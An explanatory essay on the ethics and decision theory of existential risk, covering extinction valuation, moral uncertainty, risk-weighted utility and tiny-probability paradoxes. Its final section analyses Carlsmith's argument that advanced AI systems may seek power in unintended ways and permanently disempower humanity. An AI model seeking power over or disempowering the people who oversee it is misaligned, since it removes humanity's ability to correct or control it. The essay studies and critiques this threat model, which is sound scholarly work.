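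People who want to persuade others to prevent extinction often emphasise how dangerous the world is, but the more dangerous it remains, the fewer future lives there are to save. They can avoid this problem by arguing that humanity will be very safe once it gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this claim the Time of Perils Hypothesis and doubts it.

A second mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the risk over all of history. Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This is correct only if the reduction applies to the entire billion years those lives would span, and people alive today can do little about the risks of the distant future. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century must be below about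 two in a million.

Together, these corrections can change which project looks best. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme against biological threats would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved, on the most favourable of their three models. Thorstad assumed a 20% risk of extinction per century and counted only the reduction in this century's risk, which raised the estimate to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

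The third mistake is to assume that there will be as many people as the Earth can support. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, and the rate is falling. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if the rate settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will be born.

That projection extends current trends for centuries, so it could easily be wrong. Thorstad's model also leaves out digital minds, which could be copied in huge numbers. Still, the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of more than a million, even though the ethics is the same in both. So even a badness term from an explicit moral theory can depend mostly on forecasts.

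### The case for prevention that counts only the living

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

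Their proposals for the US government include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. The calculation has five steps:

1. The whole package costs less than $400 billion over a decade and reduces the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. This saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
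4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and officials discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion.

Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers, and on assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. But the risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the first step is a judgment. They defend it by saying that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. On their cautious assumptions, the package would not be worth the money if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

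Shulman and Thornley also treat all of Ord's 10% for AI as a chance of at least 5 billion deaths, although it includes permanent dystopias. If much of that 10% comes from outcomes like C, in which nobody dies, AI is less deadly than their calculation implies.

Shulman and Thornley avoid basing their case on future generations partly because that argument would justify too much spending. If a trillion future lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves a billion of them in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $7 quadrillion, around 60 times what the world produces in a year. A government that accepted this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon replace it. Shulman and Thornley therefore recommend that people who care about the far future support ordinary cost-benefit analysis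 in politics.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't support everything such people want. A refuge where a few hundred people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation would do almost nothing for the average person alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend on refuges only what present citizens are willing to pay.

### Whether people alive today should want a delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers only the interests of existing people, but asks when to launch AI that far surpasses humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because without it everyone alive today will die of something else. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they can expect another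 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − probability of failure) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any probability of failure below about 97%. The limit is that high because the gain in lifespan is huge. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be about 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

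(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the current annual death rate of 1 in 40, m₁ is the rate of 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. The formula then gives a best launch time of about eight months, when the chance of killing everyone is 18.6%. If the risk halves each year instead, the best time to launch is after about two and a half years, when the risk is 3.4%.

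The total view gives a very different answer. About 62 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lose roughly that many lives if a successful launch would have saved them. Suppose a trillion future lives are also at stake and each counts as much as a present one. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is worth waiting until the risk reaches about 0.06%, which takes around 55 years. This rough calculation ignores other dangers during the delay, but it shows how much the answer depends on whether future people count. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best from an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live.

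In Bostrom's more complicated models, the length of the delay changes but usually isn't very long. People who care less about the distant future, or who value their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now, should generally wait longer. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests developing the technology quickly and being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

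In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. A weakness of the analysis is that existing people want more than to live longer. Bostrom considers grandparents who would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, and replies that young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. But many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died, and no similar wish favors hurrying.

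Bostrom's conclusion is compatible with Shulman and Thornley's, because existing people can benefit from safety research that makes a launch less dangerous and still lose from a delay if they die before it ends. Shulman and Thornley list missed cures among the ways very cautious regulation would harm the present generation.

Different views of extinction therefore support different policies:

| View | Spending on safety | Delaying AI for decades | Refuges |
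|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, if future lives are good | Yes, even at great cost | Yes, if the risk keeps falling | Yes |
| Person-affecting view | Yes, at a moderate cost | Only in unusual cases | Hardly ever |
| Strict asymmetry | If the deaths matter more than the miserable lives prevented | Under the same condition | No |
| Strongly suffering-focused view | For preventing futures full of suffering | If it makes such futures less likely | Probably not |
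| Conserving humanity | Yes | Perhaps, depending on what else is lost | Yes |

Concern for the far future doesn't always depend on the total view. In 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism*, Greaves argues that people can plausibly improve the average well-being of future generations without changing how many people live. Someone who doesn't care whether humanity lasts another million years can still care how well people would live during that time.

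### Whether uncertainty about ethics is a kind of risk

Someone who can't decide between these views might treat the uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. If you give the total view a 10% chance of being right and a person-affecting view 90%, the expected loss from D is

0.1 × 10.08 billion + 0.9 × 80 million = 1.08 billion lives

Even a small chance that future people count would then make D more than 13 times as bad as it is if they don't.

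In *Introducing 'Merely Normative' Risk* (2008), the philosopher Richard Chappell asks whether this kind of uncertainty should matter as much as uncertainty about facts. A 10% chance that a fetus has a mature mind is a factual risk. If you know exactly what its mind is like, but think there is a 10% chance that killing such a being is as bad as killing an adult, the risk is "merely normative". Chappell considers giving such risks full weight, some weight or none.

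Giving full weight to moral uncertainty has strange results. If you think there is a 1% chance that masturbation is as bad as killing someone, you should be indifferent between masturbating and firing a gun out of the window with a 1% chance of killing someone. One reply is that nobody should give that moral claim a probability as high as 1%. Andrew Sepielli adds that absurd factual beliefs lead to equally absurd advice. If you thought that snapping your fingers had a 1% chance of killing someone, it might be rational never to snap them.

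With extinction, the problem arises without an absurd belief, because the total view is a serious theory and the numbers are so large. If 50 quadrillion future lives are at stake, someone who gives the total view a one in a million chance must add 500 million lives to the expected loss from D, over six times the loss among the living. Greaves and Ord show that this effect is quite general. When populations are large enough, people who maximise expected moral value choose what the total view, or a close relative of it, recommends, even if they think it is probably false. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who conclude that the method must be wrong. A small credence in a suffering-focused view can have a similarly large effect in the opposite direction.

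The method also needs a common unit for different theories, much as adding Irene's utilities to Paul's required one. Greaves and Ord compare four people with a well-being of 50 each and sixteen people with 25 each. The second group's total is 200 higher, but its average is 25 lower. Someone unsure whether total or average well-being matters could make either group come out better by multiplying one theory's numbers by a million. The calculation for D is safer, because an existing person's death can be equally bad on the total view and the person-affecting view.

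Chappell's main objection, in *Evidence, Reasons and Normative Doubts* (2008), is that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. The friend's hidden coin could have landed either way, but the total view, if true, is true in every possible world. Chappell argues that our evidence therefore leaves no real possibility that it is false. People who are unsure have failed to reason perfectly, and their failure doesn't create a risk they should take into account.

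A commenter replied with the example of a machine that, at the press of a button, computes two extremely distant digits of pi and destroys the world if both are 2. Those digits couldn't have been different either, but anyone who can't calculate them should treat pressing the button as a 1% chance of disaster. Chappell admitted that people with limited minds may need a looser standard of what is reasonable. The example seems to defeat his objection as he first stated it, because we can be uncertain about necessary truths.

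Another commenter, Paul Gowder, can judge one moral theory more plausible than another, but sees no evidence for how much more. The machine doesn't solve this problem. We know that each pair of digits should come up about 1% of the time, but nobody has a similar reason to give the total view 10% rather than 0.1%. The expected loss from D is 1.08 billion lives at 10% and about 90 million at 0.1%.

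Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that people do anything wrong by ignoring the risk that their moral beliefs are mistaken. He compares two cases. Carla adds syrup to a cake for a fundraiser, although there is a small chance that the bottle contains arsenic. Martha eats a steak, although she isn't certain that eating meat is permissible. Weatherson thinks that Carla acts wrongly even if the cake turns out to be safe, but that Martha does nothing wrong if eating meat is in fact permissible. In his view, Martha could abstain only out of a desire to avoid wrongdoing as such, which he considers an unattractive motive. But she might also abstain because she cares about the cow and is unsure how much its life matters.

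If Weatherson is right, developers who are nearly certain, and correct, that future people don't count may ignore their remaining doubt. They would still resemble Carla in one respect, because their system has a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people whose lives they know matter.

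## How probability and badness are combined

If we measure badness by expected deaths, a 1% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain loss of 80 million lives. The Pareto principle gave the same result when everyone cared only about their own survival. To judge whether that result is right, an analyst needs a rule for combining probability with badness.

### A list that combines nothing

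Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, avoid choosing a rule. They define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They write the answer as a set of triplets:

risk = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Each triplet contains a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk as probability *and* consequence. They find "probability *times* consequence" misleading because the product can make a rare disaster equal to a frequent minor accident. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, notes that analysts can apply various measures of risk to a list of these triplets.

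The list of triplets is probably the best candidate for a purely descriptive definition. An analyst who makes the list doesn't have to decide how much a small chance of a great harm matters. The analyst also doesn't have to trade one kind of harm against another, because x can contain several numbers, such as deaths and property losses. Outcome C got a zero when deaths were the only measure, but its entry in the list can be "no deaths, permanent loss of human control", which Irene and Paul can both accept.

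Kaplan and Garrick's wording is partly evaluative. "Damage" suggests that the consequences are bad, and they say that an heir who doesn't know whether to expect $1 million or $2 million faces uncertainty but hardly risk. Analysts can avoid this by replacing "damage" with "consequence" and listing good outcomes too, but readers then can't tell from the list which outcomes are risks.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category for everything nobody has thought of and estimating its probability partly from the fact that no such event has happened yet. The consequences are harder to estimate, since nobody can say how many people an unimagined accident would kill.

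The main drawback of the list is that it often can't rank two risks. Suppose one chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills one person, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills fifty. Kaplan and Garrick would draw a curve for each plant, showing the probability of at least a given number of deaths:

| Number of deaths | One-death plant | Fifty-death plant |
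|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 2 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 50 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |

The curves cross, so each plant is worse in one respect. If one curve were higher at some points and never lower, we could rank the plants by assuming only that more deaths are worse. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, cites Christian Tarsney's argument that respect for stochastic dominance may be the only thing all reasonable decision theories share.

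Analysts can reduce each risk curve to a single number, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this loses much information. They would rather show decision-makers both curves and ask whether the preferred design is worth its extra cost. This works for a choice between two reactors, but a regulator who has to rank a thousand hazards, or write a general rule in advance, also needs a consistent way to compare curves.

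### Spread and worst cases

Expected value is the most common way to get a single number. It gives the one-death plant 0.001 expected deaths and the fifty-death plant 0.0005.

Investors often measure risk differently. In the 1950s the economists Harry Markowitz and James Tobin used the standard deviation of an investment's returns, or its square, the variance:

variance = p₁ × (x₁ − m)² + p₂ × (x₂ − m)² + … + pₙ × (xₙ − m)²

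Variance measures how far outcomes tend to fall from the expected value, m. Suppose survival is worth 1 and extinction 0. If the probability of extinction is p, the variance is p × (1 − p). A 1% chance of extinction and a 99% chance both give a variance of 0.0099, and certain extinction gives zero. Reducing the probability from 99% to 50% would raise the variance to its maximum of 0.25.

Variance measures how unpredictable the result is, not how bad it is. Swapping the values of survival and extinction would leave the variance unchanged. This is harmless in Markowitz's theory because investors also consider the expected return, so they have no reason to prefer a certain loss.

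In 1970 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed another way to compare spread. If you move probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends and keep the average the same, you increase the risk. By this standard a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths is riskier than 80 million certain deaths. Many people feel the same way, but the standard can only compare distributions with the same average, so it can't compare a 1% chance of extinction with a 99% chance.

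Expected shortfall looks only at the bad end of the distribution. An analyst chooses a share of cases, such as the worst 5%, and averages the harm in them. For the invented deployment, the worst 5% of cases by number of deaths consist of D (everyone dies, 1%), B (a million people die, 3%) and 1% in which nobody dies. The average is

(0.01 × 8 billion + 0.03 × 1 million + 0.01 × 0) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 1.6 billion deaths

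If the analyst averages only the worst 1% of cases, the result is 8 billion. It would still be 8 billion if the probability of D rose to 99%, because the worst 1% of cases already consist entirely of D. The arithmetic is descriptive, but someone has to decide how much of the distribution to ignore.

### Buchak's rule for caution

Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, takes the whole distribution into account but can give more weight to its bad end. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. You are certain to get at least u₁, and each better outcome offers an improvement that you get with some probability. Then:

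value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

P₂ is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the second-worst, P₃ the probability of getting one at least as good as the third-worst, and so on. The risk function r turns these probabilities into weights. It must rise continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r leaves every probability unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r squares them, a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, which is one way to be cautious.

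With squared probabilities, a 99% chance of survival is worth 0.99² = 0.9801. A 1% chance of extinction therefore costs 0.0199 instead of 0.01. The table compares this rule with the others:

| Probability of extinction | Expected loss | Variance | Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | Loss with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0199 |
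| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives an example of the caution that Buchak's theory permits. Sheila, a birdwatcher, gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees, and pleasure is all she cares about. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. Under expected utility theory she should gamble, because the expected number of new species is 50 rather than 49. Pettigrew thinks she could reasonably take the 49, and Buchak's theory allows this if r(0.5) is less than 0.49.

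The theory also separates caution from how good an outcome is, whereas utilities based on gambles combine the two. The cautious version of Irene would gamble to escape C only if she had at least a 71% chance of A, so C had a utility of 0.71 for her, even though she thought it was exactly halfway between D and A. Buchak can give C a utility of 0.5 and attribute the higher chance Irene required to caution, because 0.71² is about 0.5.

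A change of rule can reverse a decision even if nothing else changes. Suppose Irene's original utilities (0.95 for C and 0.99 for B) measure how good she thinks those outcomes are. Deploying the system had an expected utility of 0.9892, which was better than 0.985 for a world without it. With squared probabilities, deployment is worth

0.99² × 0.95 + 0.98² × 0.04 + 0.95² × 0.01 ≈ 0.979

Irene would now refuse to deploy, although she has not changed her mind about how likely or how good any outcome is.

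Squaring the probability of survival also affects which safety measures seem worthwhile. This kind of caution gives the same reduction in risk more weight when survival is already likely. Cutting the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% adds about 0.002 to the squared probability, but cutting it from 99% to 98.9% adds only about 0.00002. Expected value treats the two reductions alike.

Someone could be even more cautious and judge every option only by its worst possible outcome, but then a 1% chance of extinction would be as bad as a 99% chance. Easwaran generalises Buchak's rule so that the worst outcome can have absolute priority while a lower chance of it is still better.

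### When caution favours extinction

In these examples extinction is the worst possible outcome, so caution makes a risk of extinction look worse. Pettigrew adds a future worse than extinction, in which 10 billion people at a time live in unremitting pain for a billion years. He assumes this future would be exactly as bad as an equally long blissful one would be good.

Suppose a donation towards humanity's survival raises the probability of the blissful future by three in 10 billion and that of the miserable one by one in 10 billion. In expected value, the gain from the extra chance of bliss is three times the loss from the extra chance of misery. But Pettigrew gives the blissful future an initial probability of only one in a million. Squaring makes an increase in such a small probability almost worthless, whereas it doubles the weight of the extra chance of misery. The loss is then more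 than 300,000 times the gain. With these numbers, it is better under Buchak's rule to donate instead to a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity.

Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude. In the later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the argument's moral assumptions. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even very cautious people might do better to reduce future dangers directly than to prevent a future altogether. This seems right if they can make the miserable future less likely without making extinction more likely.

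When other people bear the risk, someone also has to decide whose caution counts. Buchak proposes that we use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together. Five would accept a dangerous stretch to reach the summit, and three would not. He thinks the leader should turn back, but he finds Buchak's principle too strict because it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one in a million chance that the person bearing it would object. He would give cautious people extra weight but not a veto.

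Combining people's attitudes to risk is harder for the distant future, because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that nobody has found a suitable principle for such cases. An analyst who picks a risk function for a whole society is making a moral choice.

### Whether multiplying is a moral rule

An expected death toll is purely descriptive, but calling the risk with the higher toll *worse* is evaluative. Hansson calls weighing outcomes by their probability "normatively controversial" and illustrates its implications with a passage from 1985. According to that passage, the worst reactor meltdown that analysts normally considered would kill 50,000 people but had a probability of only one in 100 million per reactor per year. It therefore contributed about 2% of the average health effects of reactor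 accidents. Someone could accept all these figures and still think that this accident deserved more than 2% of the attention.

One defence of multiplying probability by badness is that rationality requires it, so it needs no moral premise. This defence works best for von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which are constructed to match preferences about gambles. Death tolls are not constructed that way, so an analyst who ranks risks by expected deaths has to assume that each additional death is equally bad and that harms matter in exact proportion to their probability.

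Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, tests these assumptions with two comparisons. One, like the example of the two chemical plants, is between a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. The fifty-death plant has half as many expected deaths, so the rule doesn't allow anyone to prefer the one-death plant. But someone who especially wants to avoid large disasters might reasonably prefer it.

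That person could still multiply probability by badness but count fifty deaths as more than a hundred times as bad as one. Or they could count all deaths as equally bad and change the weights on the probabilities. Squaring isn't enough, because it roughly doubles the weighted badness of both accidents and leaves their order unchanged. They would need a risk function that gives even more weight to very rare disasters.

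Hansson also compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so exposing the one person is better under the rule. Many people would find this unfair because of how it distributes the danger. Extra concern about large disasters can't explain their reaction, because only exposing the hundred could kill several people.

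Expected value has a good defence in the case of the two plants. Suppose either plant would endanger the same million people, and nobody knows who the victims would be. Each person is then twice as likely to be killed by the one-death plant as by the other. A government that chose the one-death plant to avoid a larger disaster would double everyone's risk. If it made many independent choices this way, more people would almost certainly die than if it had minimised expected deaths. Expected deaths can also be added, so separate teams can study fires, floods and reactors and combine their results. With a fixed budget, officials who maximise the expected number of lives saved will usually save the most lives.

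These reasons are strong, but they are moral ones, because they assume that it is better if fewer people die and that each person's chance of survival is what matters. The argument from many choices doesn't apply to extinction, because no further choices follow it over which the results could average out. In the case of the one person and the hundred, the person who faces a 90% chance of death has no reason to accept that the lower total is better.

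### Who imposes the risk and who consents

Hansson points out that it matters whether I endanger myself or someone else to make my fortune, even if the expected harm is the same. Intention can matter too. Throwing a brick at someone from a tall building is different from throwing it without checking whether anyone is below, and the difference isn't obviously one of probability.

An analyst could try to include such facts in the outcomes, for instance by counting every violation of a right as a harm. But if exposing people to danger without their consent is wrong in itself, it is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. The analyst would have to add badness to the outcomes in which nobody gets hurt, and the amount would depend on how great the danger had been, so the badness of an outcome would no longer be independent of the probabilities.

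It is also hard to say when imposing a risk violates someone's rights. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk stops violating a right. If any added risk violated a right, nobody could drive through a town without wronging its residents. But setting a minimum probability seems arbitrary in a moral tradition that counts stealing even a penny as a violation. Requiring everyone's consent doesn't help, since each resident could then stop everyone else from driving.

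Hansson himself proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risks, but that others may override it as part of a fair exchange. You may endanger me slightly by driving if I may do the same to you. More generally, the exposed person must benefit from a fair social system of taking risks. The proposal fits traffic well, but in the invented deployment, 8 billion people face a 1% chance of death, and most of them have no comparable power to endanger the developers. The developers could reply that everyone will benefit from the system, but then they would have to show that the benefits are large enough and reach the people who bear the risk.

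Kaplan and Garrick's list could record who imposes a risk, who benefits and who has agreed to it, which are largely matters of fact. It wouldn't show whether the arrangement was acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick argue that a risk is acceptable only as part of the best available combination of costs, benefits and risks.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

If badness has no upper limit, very unlikely disasters can dominate a decision based on expected value. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that would kill billions of people. Even if the chance that the threat is genuine is only one in a billion, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths in expectation. A lower probability wouldn't solve the problem, because the threatened harm could be greater.

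If extinction is infinitely bad, any positive chance of it has infinite expected badness. The expected badness would be the same at 1% as at one in a trillion, so no safety measure could reduce it without eliminating the chance of extinction completely.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty also arises without expected value. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than once in 10²¹ times, so you are almost certain to die that night.

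Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must accept one of three things:

- Recklessness: for any certain benefit, however good, an arbitrarily tiny chance of something sufficiently good is better.
- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a benefit, however large, can make up for a tiny decrease in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

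The same choice arises for harms. On the total view, if 50 quadrillion future lives are at stake, a one in a billion chance of extinction is an expected loss of 50 million lives. Someone who maximises expected value should then let 10 million people die to remove that chance. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) discusses a similar view, on which, for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some more extreme disaster is worse.

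Under Buchak's rule, a tiny probability still gets some weight, so a large enough prize or disaster can outweigh anything else. Caution strengthens this effect for disasters, since squaring the probability of survival roughly doubles the weight given to a tiny chance of extinction.

A simple alternative is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, but the result then depends on how finely an analyst divides the outcomes. A 1% chance of extinction could be divided into 10,000 ways for humanity to go extinct, each with a probability of one in a million, and a threshold of one in 100,000 would exclude them all. Smith therefore adds the normic account of risk to decision theory instead of relying on a probability threshold alone.

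Beckstead and Thomas suggest, but also criticise, a more careful version that ignores the most extreme outcomes at both ends of the distribution, except to break ties. With a cut-off of 2% at each end, it would ignore D, which accounts for almost all of the expected shortfall.

One could also hold that there is a limit to how good or bad things can be. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this about suffering, since another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because many came before it. A limit would also make distant events strangely relevant. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, total value might already be so near the upper limit that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly matter.

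Their other argument against timidity involves a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose someone changes the prize so that winning saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. That seems much better. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this final raffle is no better than the original. It must then deny that one of the changes was an improvement, or give up transitivity.

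These arguments give some support to expected value by showing that its rivals also have strange implications. But they don't show that recklessness is acceptable, and Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods.

The developers' 1% is far larger than the probabilities in these examples, but one person may be able to change it only by a tiny amount. Suppose 10 million people could each reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If they all ignored reductions that small, the whole 1% would remain.

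## From loss of human control to catastrophe in arguments about AI

The invented deployment assumes a 1% chance of C, in which humans permanently lose control but live in comfort, and a 1% chance of D, in which everyone dies. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, tried to argue for estimates of the actual risk. He sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could do with power over people.

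| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
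| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises nearly pass Greaves's test for a purely descriptive claim. Whether behaviour is "unintended" depends on what people meant to happen, and "power" here means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents achieve many kinds of goals. Carlsmith attributes the power-seeking to "problems with their objectives", which need only mean that the objectives lead to behaviour nobody intended, although the phrase sounds evaluative.

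The sixth premise, the bridging premise, lowers the total only from 5.4% to 5.1%, but a reader who gives it 50% gets 2.7%, and one who is sure that disempowerment would be harmless gets zero. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He must have become more worried about the facts, because a change in his values could have added at most 0.3 percentage points, by making him certain of the sixth premise.

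An appendix condenses the argument into three premises. The last is that deployed systems will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", and Carlsmith gives it 20%. The combined probability is still about 5%, but this premise joins a prediction to a value judgment, so readers can no longer reject the value judgment separately or tell how much of the doubt is about what will happen and how much is about whether it would be bad.

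### What the 95% is about

Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought much about the sixth premise. Loosely following Ord, he treats an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach, and he invites readers to substitute a definition they prefer. The premise is evaluative because his definition contains the word "value", but much of his defence of it consists of factual claims.

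He considers whether all highly intelligent systems might come to share the same good objectives because those objectives are "intrinsically right". He doubts this, because a system programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win, or to spread joy, when it becomes more intelligent, even after it learns what humans mean by "good". He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents will cooperate because cooperation serves their own goals, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this once the machines are much more powerful than we are. He also mentions that the systems might be conscious, enjoy their existence or share some human aims.

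Whether a machine can feel pleasure is a question of fact. How much its pleasure would make up for the loss of human control is a question of value, and the 95% seems to cover both. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the machines create a future that is worthless by anyone's standards, and a 10% chance that they fill it with happy minds like their own. Someone who thinks the happy future is as good as one that humans control should give the sixth premise 90%. Someone who thinks that any permanent loss of human control is a catastrophe should give it 100%. A person who finds these two views equally plausible gets

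0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

Another person could reach 95% without any moral doubt, by being certain that a future full of happy machines is enough but thinking it has only a 5% chance of happening. The two would react differently to new evidence, which the 95% figure alone does not show. If research raised the chance of such a future to 50%, the morally undecided person would lower their figure to 75%, while the other would lower it to 50%.

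Carlsmith's defence also depends on the disempowerment being unintentional. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may turn out to be right, and denies that humans have "some deep right to power over AI systems we build". He wants people to make that choice once they understand what is at stake, not to build machines that force it on them. This is close to Bostrom's argument that people who are unsure what is valuable should preserve their ability to find out. The argument is a good reason to keep control for now, but its strength depends on how wisely humans would use the extra time.

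Several reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave the sixth premise 80%, because he found it plausible that in the cases where AI systems take power, humans should have given it to them but didn't. His probabilities for the first five premises imply a 4.4% chance of disempowerment, so his overall probability was 3.5%. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the sixth premise 50%, because he thought the systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong and might even be better than ours, and his overall probability was 0.5%.

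But the reviewers disagreed far more about the facts. Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad both gave the sixth premise 98%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65% and Thorstad's was 0.00002%. Apart from one reviewer who may have misread the premise, everyone gave it at least 50%, so it could change an overall estimate by a factor of about two, while the other premises could change it by a factor of millions. However, people who agree to review a report on existential risk may have more similar values than the general public.

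*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the factual part of the argument. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and fairness. He argues that power may likewise be useful to an AI system that isn't willing to disempower humanity to get it.

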